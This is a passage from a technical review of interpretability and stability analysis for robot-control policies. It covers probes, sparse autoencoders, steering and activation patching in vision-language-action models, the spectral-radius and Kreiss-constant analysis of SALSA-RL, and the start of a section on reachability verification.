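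Three studies changed these activations to see how this affected the actions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) altered individual neurons. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) compared five VLAs and a smaller policy without language. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) traced the effect of changed instructions through two models.

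All these models learned by imitating demonstrations, without a reward. Reinforcement learning might change which features drive the actions, but none of the three studies tested this.

### How the models output actions

| Model | Action output | Studied by |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Discrete tokens | Häon and colleagues |
| π0-FAST | Discrete tokens | Häon and colleagues |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Continuous chunk of 8 actions, by regression | Grant and colleagues |
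| X-VLA | Continuous chunk, by flow matching | Grant and colleagues |
| SmolVLA | Continuous chunk of 50 actions, by flow matching | Grant and colleagues |
| GR00T N1.5 | Continuous chunk of 16 actions, by flow matching | Grant and colleagues |
| GR00T N1.7 | Continuous chunk, by flow matching | Wulff and Cangelosi |
| π0.5 | Continuous chunk of 50 actions, by flow matching | Grant and colleagues; Wulff and Cangelosi |

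OpenVLA represents an action as seven numbers, which describe the movement and rotation of the robot's hand and the state of its gripper. It divides each number's range into 256 bins and outputs one token per number, just as a language model outputs words. OpenVLA-OFT is a version of the model that outputs the numbers directly as continuous values.

Flow matching turns random noise into an action over several steps. Suppose the demonstrated action is 0.2 and the noise is 0.8. In training, the network might receive the halfway point, 0.5, and learn to output the velocity from the noise to the action, 0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6. To act, the model starts with new random noise and moves it along the predicted velocities, in ten small steps for π0.5. The same observation can therefore lead to different actions, depending on the noise.

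In π0.5 and both GR00T models, a vision-language model processes the images and the instruction, and a separate network, the action expert, does the flow matching.

### Reading a feature and changing it

The simplest way to read a feature is a linear probe, a formula fitted to recorded activations h:

ŷ = w · h + b.

Here ŷ might estimate how far the hand is about to move sideways, and w is the direction in the activations that carries this information. Researchers often score a probe by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to four VLAs and found that states were generally easier to read than actions. However, they first averaged the activations over all tokens, which may have removed some information about actions.

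Unlike a probe, which requires somebody to decide in advance what to look for, a sparse autoencoder finds features without labels. It is a separate network with two parts. The encoder converts the activations into a much longer list of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder reconstructs the activations from the nonzero values. In one setup for π0.5, Grant and colleagues expanded 1,024 activations into 8,192 features, with at most 64 active at once. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the aim is to separate concepts mixed together in the original activations. One feature might then be active mainly when the task involves a bowl.

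A feature can track an action without helping to cause it. If a network calculates the speed of the robot's hand in one layer and no later layer uses the result, a probe can still read the speed accurately, but deleting the feature doesn't change the robot's actions.

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept the scene the same but changed the instruction to name another object within reach. Probes could identify the new target from the activations with high accuracy, but the robot model π0.5 usually went for the old one. On a set of simulated tasks from LIBERO, a common benchmark for robot arms, it went for the old target in 86.5% of trials and the new one in 13.0%. On a real robot, the figures were 80.8% and 10.8%.

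Grant and colleagues found a similar gap with sparse autoencoders. For π0.5, the best feature for a concept such as "open" could pick out the tasks that involved it with 100% accuracy. But switching off single features left the success rate unchanged in 54% of the concept-task combinations they tried, and in 92% for OpenVLA-OFT. Some of these features may be irrelevant to the action, while others may have backups elsewhere in the network.

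To show that a feature causes an action, researchers have to change the feature. Steering adds a chosen amount to the activations or sets them to a chosen value. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "left" or "right" in the instruction, then repeat one run with a single layer's activations copied from the other. If the output changes, that layer carries information that later layers use.

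### Steering with "fast" and "slow" neurons

Häon and colleagues label neurons with words. Each neuron in a feed-forward layer adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the layer's output. OpenVLA and π0-FAST produce actions as tokens from a language model's vocabulary, so an analyst can convert each neuron's vector into a score for every token in that vocabulary. In the language model underlying π0-FAST, one neuron's highest-scoring tokens include "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys". This method needs no extra training data, but it cannot label the neurons of a flow-matching action expert, because the expert outputs velocities instead of tokens.

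One experiment tested groups of 10 or 20 OpenVLA neurons whose top tokens related to "fast" or "slow", holding their activations at a fixed value while the model carried out ten long LIBERO tasks. The hand moved 27.73% further on average with the fast neurons than with the slow ones, and up to 148.54% further in some settings. The effect sizes ranged from -0.09 to 1.42 standard deviations, so in at least one setting the hand moved slightly further with the slow neurons. These figures don't show how much either group changed the robot's normal behaviour.

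Häon and colleagues did include the unmodified model in their tests on a real robot arm. They fine-tuned π0-FAST on 75 demonstrations of moving a toy penguin into a basket along paths of different heights, and 120 of putting a toy seal on a plate at different speeds. None of the instructions mentioned height or speed. Over ten runs each, steering with the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, and steering with the "slow" neurons produced the slowest movements. Both had a stronger effect than adding the words to the instruction, while random neurons made little difference. Steering with the "high" or "fast" neurons produced roughly the same motion as no intervention, so steering worked in only one direction on each task.

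The speed test is weaker evidence than the height test. It computed the steered actions at every step, but the robot executed only the unmodified one. The test therefore shows only that the slow neurons reduced the movement the model proposed in states it reached without steering. We don't know whether a robot steered throughout would have finished the task.

Holding neurons at a fixed value also ignores what the robot is currently doing. Buurmeijer and colleagues intervene only when a probe's reading leaves a chosen range, and add the smallest vector that brings it back. If the reading is too high, the vector is

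u = (y_max - ŷ) w / ‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. For example, if w = (3, 4), the reading is 0.5 and the limit is 0.3, then u = (-0.024, -0.032), which lowers the reading by exactly 0.2. In simulation and on a real robot, this helped π0.5 stay within chosen limits while still performing its tasks. The formula guarantees only that the probe's reading stays within the limit, and the action may still exceed it if the probe is wrong or later layers undo the change.

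### Good reconstruction, failed tasks

To steer a model with a sparse autoencoder, a researcher changes some of the autoencoder's features and passes the rebuilt activations back to the model. Rebuilding the activations without changing any features should therefore leave the robot's behaviour intact. Grant and colleagues tested this by letting the models act on activations rebuilt this way.

The autoencoders reconstructed OpenVLA's activations with an R² of 0.87 to 0.96, but when these reconstructions replaced the originals, the robot failed every task unless only the last layer was replaced. The paper attributes this to OpenVLA's discrete action tokens. The model picks the token with the highest score, so a small error can change the choice, and each wrong token affects the ones that follow. OpenVLA-OFT, which doesn't use discrete action tokens, still succeeded in about 80% of episodes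 on average with reconstructed activations.

Averaging activations over all token positions, which researchers often do to get one short summary, can sharply reduce the success of policies with continuous outputs. When Grant and colleagues did this for π0.5 in the original March 2026 version of their paper, success fell from 96% to 8%, although the autoencoder's R² was above 0.95. Reconstructing each token's activations separately kept success at 94%.

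The high R² is misleading because an autoencoder trained on averages only has to reproduce averages. Suppose an activation is 1 in the tokens for reaching towards a cup and -1 in the tokens for lifting it. The average is 0, which the autoencoder can rebuild perfectly, but putting 0 back into every token erases the difference between reaching and lifting.

A later revision of the paper shows that the effect depends on the model. The table gives average success rates on LIBERO tasks, with autoencoders applied to the layers that produce the actions.

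| Model | Unmodified | Each token rebuilt separately | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |

Averaging activations across tokens fails badly for π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, makes almost no difference for SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5, and works better than keeping tokens separate for X-VLA. Grant and colleagues suggest that activations vary less from token to token in the last three models.

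Success also depends on how the activations are put back into the model. In small matched tests, replacing the original activations with averaged reconstructions reduced success to 2.0% on GR00T N1.5 and 3.3% on X-VLA. Keeping the originals and adding only the autoencoder's edit gave success rates of 82.0% and 100%. It is therefore unclear how much of the contrast in the table comes from the models themselves. There is no such result for π0.5.

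### Replaying another task's activations

Grant and colleagues also used activation patching over whole episodes. They recorded the activations of π0.5's action expert during one task and wrote them into the expert at every step of another. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, the resulting actions were closer in direction to those of the recorded task, and the robot completed its assigned task in only 2.6% of episodes. The specific content of the activations matters, because random activations of the same size disrupted the robot but produced actions closer to those of the recorded task in only 45.5% of 200 episodes, about chance level.

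The effect also grows with the dose. The table shows what happened when they mixed recorded and live activations.

| Share of recorded activations | Episodes resembling the recorded task | Assigned task completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 of 35 | 34 of 35 |
| 25% | 4 of 35 | 19 of 35 |
| 50% | 34 of 35 | 3 of 35 |
| 100% | 35 of 35 | 4 of 35 |

The result is less clear for other models. The original paper reported 99.8% for X-VLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5. When the revision also counted near-ties, the figures fell to 52.8% and 6.7%.

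For flow-matching models, the starting noise also affects the results of such experiments. Overwriting π0.5's activations with recorded ones reproduced the recorded action exactly when the noise was also the same. With fresh noise, the errors in two tests were 2.18 and 3.73, larger than the action's size of 1.03. The main simulations did not control for the noise, but a later experiment on a real robot arm did.

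In that experiment, Grant and colleagues moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recorded task and overwrote the last two of the expert's 18 layers with the recorded activations. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position and closed on nothing. Without the intervention, the policy reached the object in its new position. Grant and colleagues take this as evidence that the recorded activations contain a movement tied to fixed coordinates. But overwriting those layers leaves the camera images almost no way to influence the action, so the arm was in effect playing back a recording, and any recording would miss an object that had been moved.

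Another experiment gives better evidence of how π0.5 normally works. Grant and colleagues replaced the model's instruction with meaningless filler and added a single direction to an early layer of its vision-language model. They calculated this direction from the difference between runs with the real instruction and runs with filler. The robot then completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 episodes, compared with 12 with filler alone, 6 with a random direction and 139 with the real instruction. The later layers still had to compute the movement from the images, so the direction seems to specify which task to perform. The same edit failed on SmolVLA, where the signal differs between token positions. Grant and colleagues did not test whether the direction could override a conflicting instruction.

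### How changed instructions affect the action expert

Wulff and Cangelosi studied π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 after fine-tuning on demonstrations of ten long LIBERO tasks. They took 10,000 steps from recorded demonstrations and changed the instructions in five ways: substituting synonyms, using more general words ("fruit" for "apple"), reversing directions ("right" for "left"), naming objects that were not in the scene, and removing the text. For each layer of the action expert, they measured how the altered activations affected the flow-matching error, which is the gap between the predicted velocity and the one that leads to the demonstrated action.

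Activation patching requires a separate run for every layer and position, so the researchers relied mainly on attribution patching, an estimate that takes less compute. It multiplies the difference between two activations by the slope of the error at one of them. This works if the relationship between activation and error is close to linear, but it can miss a large effect where the curve is flat, just as gradient-based input attribution can when an action is clipped.

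They checked the estimates against real activation patching on selected layers. The correlation between the two was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 for π0.5. With reversed directions, four of π0.5's layers had estimated effects of at most 0.0013, while the measured effects were between about -0.05 and -0.35. A map of π0.5 based on the estimates alone would therefore be unreliable.

The more reliable results for GR00T N1.7 show that language has its main effect in the early layers of the expert. The effect follows a repeating pattern that matches the layers where information from the vision-language model enters. Reversed directions had some of the largest effects, while naming an absent object had about as little effect as using a synonym.

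These experiments used recorded steps, with no real or simulated robot, and measured every error against the original demonstration. If the instruction changes from "left" to "right" and the model correctly aims right, the error rises, just as it would if the model made a worse prediction. The study can therefore show that language affects the predicted action, but not that the model understands the instruction.

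Grant and colleagues also revised their evidence that π0.5 hardly needs language. They first reported that, on tasks with different goals in the same scene, the model succeeded 80.0% of the time with an empty instruction and 83.3% with the correct one. In the revision, its success rate with an empty instruction was only 5.8% on these tasks, where the images alone don't reveal the goal, and 31.6% and 55.0% on two other sets of tasks.

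### Predicting an action or only shifting it

The interventions in all three studies show that changing internal activations can shift an action or its predicted velocity, but they do not predict what a model will do in an untested situation.

Probes come closer to predicting actions. Grant and colleagues could read π0.5's action from its activations with an R² of 0.97 to 0.98. *UniLAP* (2026) tested a probe on held-out recordings and found that a policy's internal features contained information about the next action chunk. However, the probe's target was the recorded action, which may differ from the one the policy would choose.

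Even a perfect probe of this kind would add little to forecasting the action, because running the rest of the model with the noise fixed gives the action itself. Probes are more useful for steering or predicting something the model does not output. For example, *Progress Probes P²* (2026) uses probes to monitor a robot during a run.

Grant and colleagues derive one prediction about new situations from their internal analysis. If the model ties its movements to fixed coordinates, it should fail when objects are moved from their training positions. In such a test, π0.5's success rate fell from 92–98% to 8–38%. Other researchers had already reported such failures in 2025, so the analysis offers an explanation for a known weakness. The prediction also doesn't specify which action the robot will take.

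## Stability analysis of the action sequence (SALSA-RL)

SALSA-RL (stability analysis in the latent space of actions), which Li and Maulik released in 2025 and revised in March 2026, uses a policy designed to be easier to analyze than the networks examined with probes and patching. The policy stores its previous action as a short list of numbers and multiplies that list by a matrix to get the next action. An analyst can take the matrix for any state, including states the machine has never visited, and use standard mathematical tools to determine whether repeated multiplication by it would make the numbers grow, shrink or oscillate.

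### From one action to the next

Li and Maulik record a trained agent's actions over 1,500 episodes and train two small networks on these actions. The encoder turns an action into a list of numbers z, called a latent vector, and the decoder turns z back into the action. For Lunar Lander, the mean squared error stays below 0.000008 for every permitted pair of throttle settings, so the recovered settings are typically off by less than 0.003.

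The new policy then repeats four operations at every step:

1. The encoder turns the last executed action into z.
2. A third network, the actor, reads the current state and outputs a square matrix A.
3. The policy replaces z with (I + A)z, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged.
4. The decoder turns the new z into the next action, and the software clips it to the machine's limits.

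For example, if z is (0.2, 0.4) and A multiplies the first number by -0.5 and the second by 0.25, the result is (-0.1, 0.1). Adding this to z gives the new z, (0.1, 0.5). If A is zero, z stays the same and the policy repeats its last action. Reinforcement learning adjusts only the actor, using a standard method such as TD3 or PPO, while the encoder and decoder stay fixed.

Li and Maulik recommend a latent vector longer than the action, usually about twice as long. They use at least three numbers for the pendulum's single torque. Three were too few for Bipedal Walker's four motor speeds, and the policy did not learn to walk.

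### The spectral radius and its map

When a matrix multiplies one of its eigenvectors, it changes only the vector's length or sign. The scaling factor is called an eigenvalue, and the spectral radius is the largest absolute value of the matrix's eigenvalues. Repeated multiplication by the matrix eventually shrinks every vector if the spectral radius is below 1, and makes some vectors grow without limit if it is above 1. Li and Maulik call the policy locally stable in a state where the spectral radius of I + A is below 1, and locally unstable where it is above 1.

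To draw a map, SALSA-RL takes a state from a run, replaces one or two of its variables with a range of other values, and computes the matrix for each hypothetical state. In the pendulum task, each map plots time against a range of values for one state variable, such as angular velocity, and a line marks where the radius equals 1. The machine doesn't have to move, and a full policy step takes about 0.36 milliseconds on a graphics processor, so 10,000 states would take a few seconds.

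The map's meaning depends on whether it shows the radius of A or of I + A. If A = 0.5I, its radius is 0.5, which looks stable, but I + A has a radius of 1.5, so z grows by 50% at every step and is 7.6 times its original length after five steps. A stable system can also look unstable. If A has eigenvalues -0.9 ± 0.8i, its radius is about 1.20, but I + A has eigenvalues 0.1 ± 0.8i and a radius of only about 0.81.

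The paper defines local stability using I + A, but its algorithm for drawing the maps uses the eigenvalues of A. Its discussions of transient growth, CartPole (another task of balancing a pole on a cart) and Humanoid also refer to the radius of A, so it is unclear which radius the maps show. If it is the radius of A, the maps show roughly how strongly the policy can change z in one step, not whether z grows.

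### A longer z is not always a larger action

Even the correct radius describes z, not the decoded action that the motor receives. Suppose an encoder stores a torque a as the pair (0.5a, 0.5), and the decoder divides the first number by the second to recover a. A torque of 0.5 becomes (0.25, 0.5). The table shows what happens when I + A multiplies these two numbers by different factors.

| Factors | Radius | New z | New torque |
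|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 | (0.225, 0.45) | 0.5 |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 1.5 | (0.375, 0.75) | 0.5 |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.9 | (0.225, 0.3) | 0.75 |

The torque stays constant when the radius is 1.5 and grows by half when it is 0.9. Li and Maulik's networks may not behave this way, but a low reconstruction error doesn't rule out the possibility, because the encoder and decoder in this example reproduce every torque perfectly.

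Li and Maulik report a related effect on the real pendulum task, where z keeps changing within each step once the pendulum is upright, while the torque stays practically constant. They explain that the policy decodes and re-encodes the action at every step, which prevents errors in z from building up. But this also violates the stability analysis's assumption that z evolves by matrix multiplication alone. Under that assumption, z could stay constant at a nonzero value only if (I + A)z = z, so I + A would have an eigenvalue of 1 and a spectral radius of at least 1.

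The policy's actions also don't fully determine the matrix A. With three latent numbers, A has nine entries, but the next action depends only on (I + A)z, where z is the current latent state. Take a case with two latent numbers, where z is (0.5, 0). If I + A multiplies both numbers by 0.5, the result is (0.25, 0). If it multiplies the first by 0.5 and the second by 1.9, the result is the same, but the spectral radius is 1.9 instead of 0.5. Training rewards the actions, so it doesn't directly favor either matrix.

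Some evidence suggests that the trained matrices are not arbitrary. Li and Maulik trained pendulum policies with a latent vector z of length 3, 4, 8 and 16, and in all of them the pendulum started in a region with a high radius and later settled in a stable one. However, the boundaries of the stable regions differed. The regions were more symmetrical in the two larger versions, while the two smaller ones showed stability only towards lower values of the plotted state variable. Whether a particular state is classed as stable could therefore change with the length of z alone.

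### Growth with a radius below 1

A spectral radius below 1 promises that z will shrink eventually, but z may grow a lot first. Take

I + A = [[0.9, 2], [0, 0.9]],

where each inner bracket is a row. Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so the radius is 0.9. Repeatedly applying this matrix to the vector (0, 1) gives:

| Step | Vector | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (2.00, 0.90) | 2.19 |
| 5 | (6.56, 0.59) | 6.59 |
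| 9 | (7.75, 0.39) | 7.76 |
| 20 | (5.40, 0.12) | 5.40 |
| 44 | (0.95, 0.01) | 0.95 |

The second number feeds into the first at every step, and for nine steps this adds more than the factor of 0.9 removes. The vector takes 44 steps to become shorter than its starting length. SALSA-RL limits every entry of A to between -1 and 1, so its actor could not output the 2 in this matrix, but an entry just below 1 would still make the vector grow to a length of about 3.9.

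This matters because Li and Maulik say their method can predict "instantaneous growth in action-norms", meaning growth in the size of the action at the next step. The spectral radius is the wrong quantity for that. One multiplication by a matrix can lengthen a vector by at most a factor equal to the matrix's norm, or largest singular value, which is about 2.35 in this example. An analyst who knows the current z can calculate (I + A)z and decode the exact next action.

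A spectral radius below 1 at every step does not guarantee that z shrinks, because the matrix in SALSA-RL changes whenever the state does. For example, the matrices [[0.5, 0.9], [0, 0.5]] and [[0.5, 0], [0.9, 0.5]] each have a spectral radius of 0.5, so repeatedly applying either one alone would eventually shrink z to almost nothing. But alternating between them makes some vectors grow by about 26% every two steps. A run that stays entirely inside the "stable" region of the map could therefore still have a growing z. Li and Maulik acknowledge that a global guarantee would require the joint spectral radius, which covers such sequences of matrices, and say that computing it is generally infeasible here.

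### The Kreiss constant

*Transient growth*, in which a vector grows before it shrinks, can occur only if the matrix is non-normal, which roughly means its eigenvectors are not at right angles. According to *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025), the Kreiss constant governs the size of this growth. Li and Maulik calculate the constant for matrices that have a radius below 1 but are clearly non-normal.

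Mitchell (2019), in *Computing the Kreiss Constant of a Matrix*, gives the standard formula for a matrix M as

K(M) = sup (|ζ| - 1) × ‖(ζI - M)⁻¹‖,

where ζ ranges over all complex numbers with absolute value above 1, the double bars denote the norm, and "sup" means the largest value or, if there is no largest, the limit that the values approach. The constant is never below 1, and it equals 1 for every normal matrix with a radius of at most 1.

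The Kreiss constant K(M) is useful because of a theorem that Heinz-Otto Kreiss published in 1962 and others later sharpened. If M has n rows, the maximum growth its powers can cause is between K(M) and e × n × K(M), where e is about 2.718. The constant is about 5.05 for the matrix in the table, so we know without computing any powers of M that some vector will grow at least fivefold and that none will grow more than about 27-fold. The actual maximum is about 7.8-fold.

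Li and Maulik's printed formula for the Kreiss constant divides by the norm of the inverse of ζI - M instead of multiplying by it. The result is infinite for every matrix, because |ζ| - 1 grows and the norm of the inverse shrinks as ζ gets larger. For example, the 1-by-1 matrix 0.9, which never makes anything grow, has a standard Kreiss constant of 1, but the printed expression gives 1.1 at ζ = 2, about 82 at ζ = 10, and keeps increasing. The error may be only in the notation, since dividing by the smallest singular value of ζI - M would be correct. But if the software used the printed formula on a limited set of ζ values, the plotted numbers mostly reflect the largest |ζ| in that set.

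The paper also applies the Kreiss constant to A rather than to I + A. For the matrix in the table, A is [[-0.1, 2], [0, -0.1]], and its Kreiss constant is only about 1.01. The analysis would therefore show almost no transient growth, even though the table's matrix lengthens z almost eightfold.

Even with the correct formula and matrix, Li and Maulik could miss the peak because they sample values of ζ. *Fast Interpolation-based Globality Certificates for Computing Kreiss Constants* (2019) warns that the region containing it can be so small that only fine sampling finds it reliably. Mitchell's algorithms avoid this by computing the constant to any chosen accuracy. The guarantee also weakens as z gets longer. The upper bound is about 8 times the constant for three latent numbers but about 348 times for 128, the largest size used for Humanoid. Chalmoukis, Tsikalas and Yakubovich (2025), in *Operators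 with small Kreiss constants*, prove that even a constant barely above 1 allows unlimited growth as the matrices get larger.

### Oscillations and repeated cycles

Li and Maulik use the imaginary parts of the eigenvalues to check whether z oscillates, since the spectral radius doesn't show this. For example, a matrix with eigenvalues 0.9 ± 0.3i shrinks z by about 5% per step in the long run and turns it by about 18 degrees, so it completes a cycle roughly every 20 steps. The check gives the same result for A and I + A, because adding I changes only the real parts. However, it misses the fastest oscillation. An eigenvalue of -0.9 reverses the sign of its eigenvector at every step, but the check would classify it as non-oscillatory because it has no imaginary part.

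Floquet analysis covers motions that repeat, such as swinging or walking. The analyst multiplies the matrices I + A from one cycle in order and finds the eigenvalues of the product. The logarithm of each eigenvalue, divided by the number of steps, is a Floquet exponent. A positive real part means small disturbances grow from one cycle to the next, and a negative one means they die out. In the alternating example, each matrix has a radius of 0.5, but the largest exponent is about 0.12, which correctly indicates growth.

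Floquet analysis therefore handles changing matrices better than a map of single states does, but it requires knowing which states the machine will pass through during the cycle. Li and Maulik calculate the exponents at the end of an episode, so an analyst who wanted them before a real run would have to simulate the run first.

### The pendulum results

In a normal pendulum run, the radius is above 1 while the policy swings the pendulum up and below 1 once it is upright. The Kreiss constant stays small and the torque settles near zero.

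Li and Maulik then raised gravity from 10 to 15 and the pendulum's mass from 1.0 to 1.1. The pendulum kept swinging without reaching the top, and the Kreiss constant spiked regularly. The spikes are consistent with a failing policy, but they appeared because the pendulum passed through different states. A map drawn in advance would not have revealed the failure, because the actor receives neither gravity nor mass as an input.

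The Floquet results for these two runs are hard to interpret. For the successful run, all three exponents were zero. Li and Maulik describe this as a maintained oscillation, but they say elsewhere that the same run settled without oscillating. If it did settle, there was no cycle to analyse. For the failed run, the largest exponent was 0.96, so a disturbance would grow about 2.6-fold at each step and about 15,000-fold over ten steps.

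The torque didn't grow that much. The product of matrices leaves out the decoder, the clipping and the encoder, which also affect a disturbance before the next step. For instance, if the torque is at its limit, a slightly larger z may produce the same torque after clipping. Li and Maulik argue that re-encoding the executed action makes the analysis valid because it keeps the calculation on the machine's real path. Re-encoding does ensure that the analyst multiplies the right matrices, but their product may still not describe how disturbances grow.

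In another test, they withheld the torque for the first 30 and last 50 steps of an episode. The radius was above 1 in both periods and fell below 1 in between, when the policy brought the pendulum upright. The actor calculates the matrix from the state, so this shows that the radius follows the pendulum's position and speed. The matrix did not affect the motion while the torque was off.

### Hovering and walking

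Li and Maulik changed the lander's task from landing to hovering slightly above the surface. They removed the rewards for touching down, added 0.2 for every step in the air, and subtracted 300 for crashing, leaving the area or touching the ground. They then mapped the radius over the lander's possible positions at several moments in four runs.

In three of the runs, the lander moved from regions with a high radius to regions with a lower radius and kept hovering. In the fourth, the map showed large unstable regions, and the lander was in a highly unstable one before it crashed.

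In other tasks, policies succeed even with a high radius. Bipedal Walker's radius stayed well above 1 for most of both episodes shown, although the robot walked normally. Li and Maulik explain that the legs have to alternate, which produces large imaginary parts. On CartPole, the radius hovered around 1 because the cart has to keep correcting the pole. On Humanoid, it also fluctuated around 1, often crossing it in both directions.

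Li and Maulik therefore say that the meaning of the radius depends on the task. In hovering, a value above 1 typically indicates risk, while in walking it is a normal part of the motion. That is reasonable, but it means an engineer with a new machine has to learn what successful runs look like before applying the threshold of 1.

### The cost in reward

SALSA-RL's policies performed about as well as ordinary ones on the simpler tasks. The table compares their average rewards over 1,000 random seeds with those of three standard methods. The SALSA-RL column gives the range of average rewards across latent vectors of 3 to 16 numbers, except for Bipedal Walker, where it excludes the three-number version because it failed.

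| Task | SALSA-RL | SAC | TD3 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | -157.1 to -149.2 | -159.3 | -147.1 | -154.8 |
| CartPole | 1,000 | 971.8 | 998.0 | 993.9 |
| Lunar Lander | 242.6 to 268.3 | 272.7 | 225.4 | 225.1 |
| Bipedal Walker | 235.1 to 280.9 | 307.3 | 310.2 | 286.2 |

These figures come from the standard landing task, not the hovering one. Performance did not clearly drop on the first three tasks, but the best walker scored about 9% lower than TD3's.

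The Humanoid experiment used a different simulator from Gymnasium's, with 21 action dimensions and 108 observation dimensions. PPO scored 10,447, while SALSA-RL scored 8,999 with 32 latent dimensions, 9,390 with 64 and 9,170 with 128. Li and Maulik call these scores comparable, although SALSA-RL's are 10% to 14% lower. An engineer might accept that loss if it came with a reliable warning of failure.

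### Does the radius give early warning?

Li and Maulik write that, in the hovering task, spikes in instability appeared several steps before any visible deviation in the state and reliably predicted crashes. They show only one crash, which isn't enough to establish reliability. In the other three runs they show, the lander also started in regions with a high radius. An alarm triggered whenever the radius exceeded 1 would have sounded in all four runs, and three of those alarms would have been false.

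SALSA-RL suggests that tracking whether the radius rises further above 1 over consecutive steps may be more informative. This could distinguish a brief excursion from a developing failure, but the paper leaves it to future work, along with measuring how much warning the method gives and how often it raises a false alarm.

It is also unclear what information the radius adds to the state. In SALSA-RL's algorithms, the matrix depends only on the state, so any information in the radius must already be in the state, though it may be hard to see. For example, a lander that is falling fast and tilting may look normal on a plot of its height alone. A fair test would compare the radius with a simple alarm based on height, speed and angle.

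Li and Maulik instead compare the radius with the raw change in the action from one step to the next. The two had a correlation of only 0.26 over one complete trajectory. The raw change fluctuated sharply while the radius was smoother, and they conclude that the radius is the better basis for an alarm. A smoother signal is easier to set a threshold for, but the comparison doesn't show that the radius predicts failures better. The weak correlation also means that the radius is a poor guide to how much the action is about to change, which is what one would most expect a measure of action stability to predict.

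The latent vector z could reveal something the executed action can't, because SALSA-RL clips the decoded action but not z. This means z may keep growing while the thrust stays at its limit, so Li and Maulik argue that instability in z shows where the policy relies on saturation. The signal lasts only one step at a time, though, because the next step starts by encoding the clipped action.

### Which policy the maps describe

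SALSA-RL requires training a new policy, so an engineer can't use it to analyse an existing SAC policy as it is. The existing agent only supplies actions for training the encoder and decoder. The matrix A comes from a new actor, which Li and Maulik train with reinforcement learning, for example over 3,000 episodes on the pendulum. The paper's abstract says the method can assess actions from pretrained agents in a "non-invasive manner", but the analysis is non-invasive only in that it doesn't change the new policy after training.

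Li and Maulik found that a SALSA-RL policy and an ordinary SAC policy for the pendulum assigned different actions across the range of angles and speeds. The SALSA-RL policy still kept the pendulum upright with 40% more mass or 20% more gravity, while the SAC policy failed in every modified version they tried. This favours the SALSA-RL policy, but it also shows that a map of one policy would not describe the other well.

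An analyst could instead train the new actor to imitate the existing agent. The actor would then be a surrogate, like ORCAID's rules, and the map would apply to the agent only as far as the two agreed. Even perfect agreement on the actions would not guarantee that the map applied to the agent, because many different matrices can produce the same actions.

### Steady actions on an unstable machine

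Li and Maulik state clearly that stability in the latent space does not guarantee the stability of the closed loop. The earlier system x' = 1.2x + a shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose z is simply the action, and the policy multiplies it by 0.95 at every step. The radius is 0.95 in every state. Starting from x = 1 and a = -0.15:

| Step | Action | x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | -0.150 | 1.0 |
| 10 | -0.090 | 2.8 |
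| 20 | -0.054 | 15.6 |

The actions shrink smoothly towards zero while x diverges, because the policy pushes the machine too weakly. Li and Maulik describe this possibility as a degenerate policy whose actions are stable but physically inappropriate.

A trained policy would usually do better than this because it responds to x. The weak policy a = -0.15x also fails, but its actions grow by 5% per step along with x, so they do reveal the failure. Li and Maulik rely on this kind of link when they say that latent stability correlates strongly with physical behaviour. The link depends on how the policy responds to the machine, and they add that strong disturbances or hard limits on the actions can break it. To guarantee that x stays within bounds, an analyst has to include both the policy and the 1.2 in the calculation.

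## Proving which actions and states are reachable

In the system x' = 1.2x + a, the strong policy a = -0.25x gives x' = 0.95x, so every x between -1 and 1 moves to a value between -0.95 and 0.95. That value is still between -1 and 1, so the same argument applies at every later step and x never leaves the range from -1 to 1.

A neural network rarely reduces to such a short formula, but software can make the same kind of argument by tracking whole sets of states. The reachable set contains every state the closed loop can enter from a given set of starting states. Computing it exactly is usually infeasible, so verification programs compute a sound over-approximation, which is a larger, simpler set that includes every reachable state. If this set contains no unsafe states, the system is safe. If it does contain some, the result is inconclusive, because those states may not be reachable.

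Sampling, by contrast, can underestimate the set of reachable states. The system can reach every state that appears in 1,000 simulated runs, but it may also reach states that don't appear in them. Simulated runs can therefore show that a policy is unsafe but cannot prove that it is safe.

### Bounding one action

Many networks consist of weighted sums and ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive, and zero otherwise. Consider the tiny policy

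a = ReLU(x + 1) - ReLU(x)

for x in the range [0, 1]. The simplest way to bound its action is to bound each part separately. ReLU(x + 1) lies in [1, 2] and ReLU(x) in [0, 1], so their difference lies in [0, 2]. This enclosure is sound but loose. Neither ReLU has a negative input here, so the action is (x + 1) - x, which is always 1. An action of 2 would require x to be 1 in the first term and 0 in the second.

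Now suppose the system follows x' = x - 0.5a. The action always subtracts 0.5, so the true range of x' is [-0.5, 0.5]. The loose action range gives a minimum of 0 - 0.5 × 2 = -1 and a maximum of 1 - 0.5 × 0 = 1, so the computed range is [-1, 1]. If values above 0.75 were unsafe, this calculation could not prove the step safe, even though the true value of x' never exceeds 0.5.

Linear bounds solve the problem by keeping x in the expressions instead of replacing it with a range. Over [0, 1], the two ReLUs output x + 1 and x, so x cancels and the action is exactly 1.

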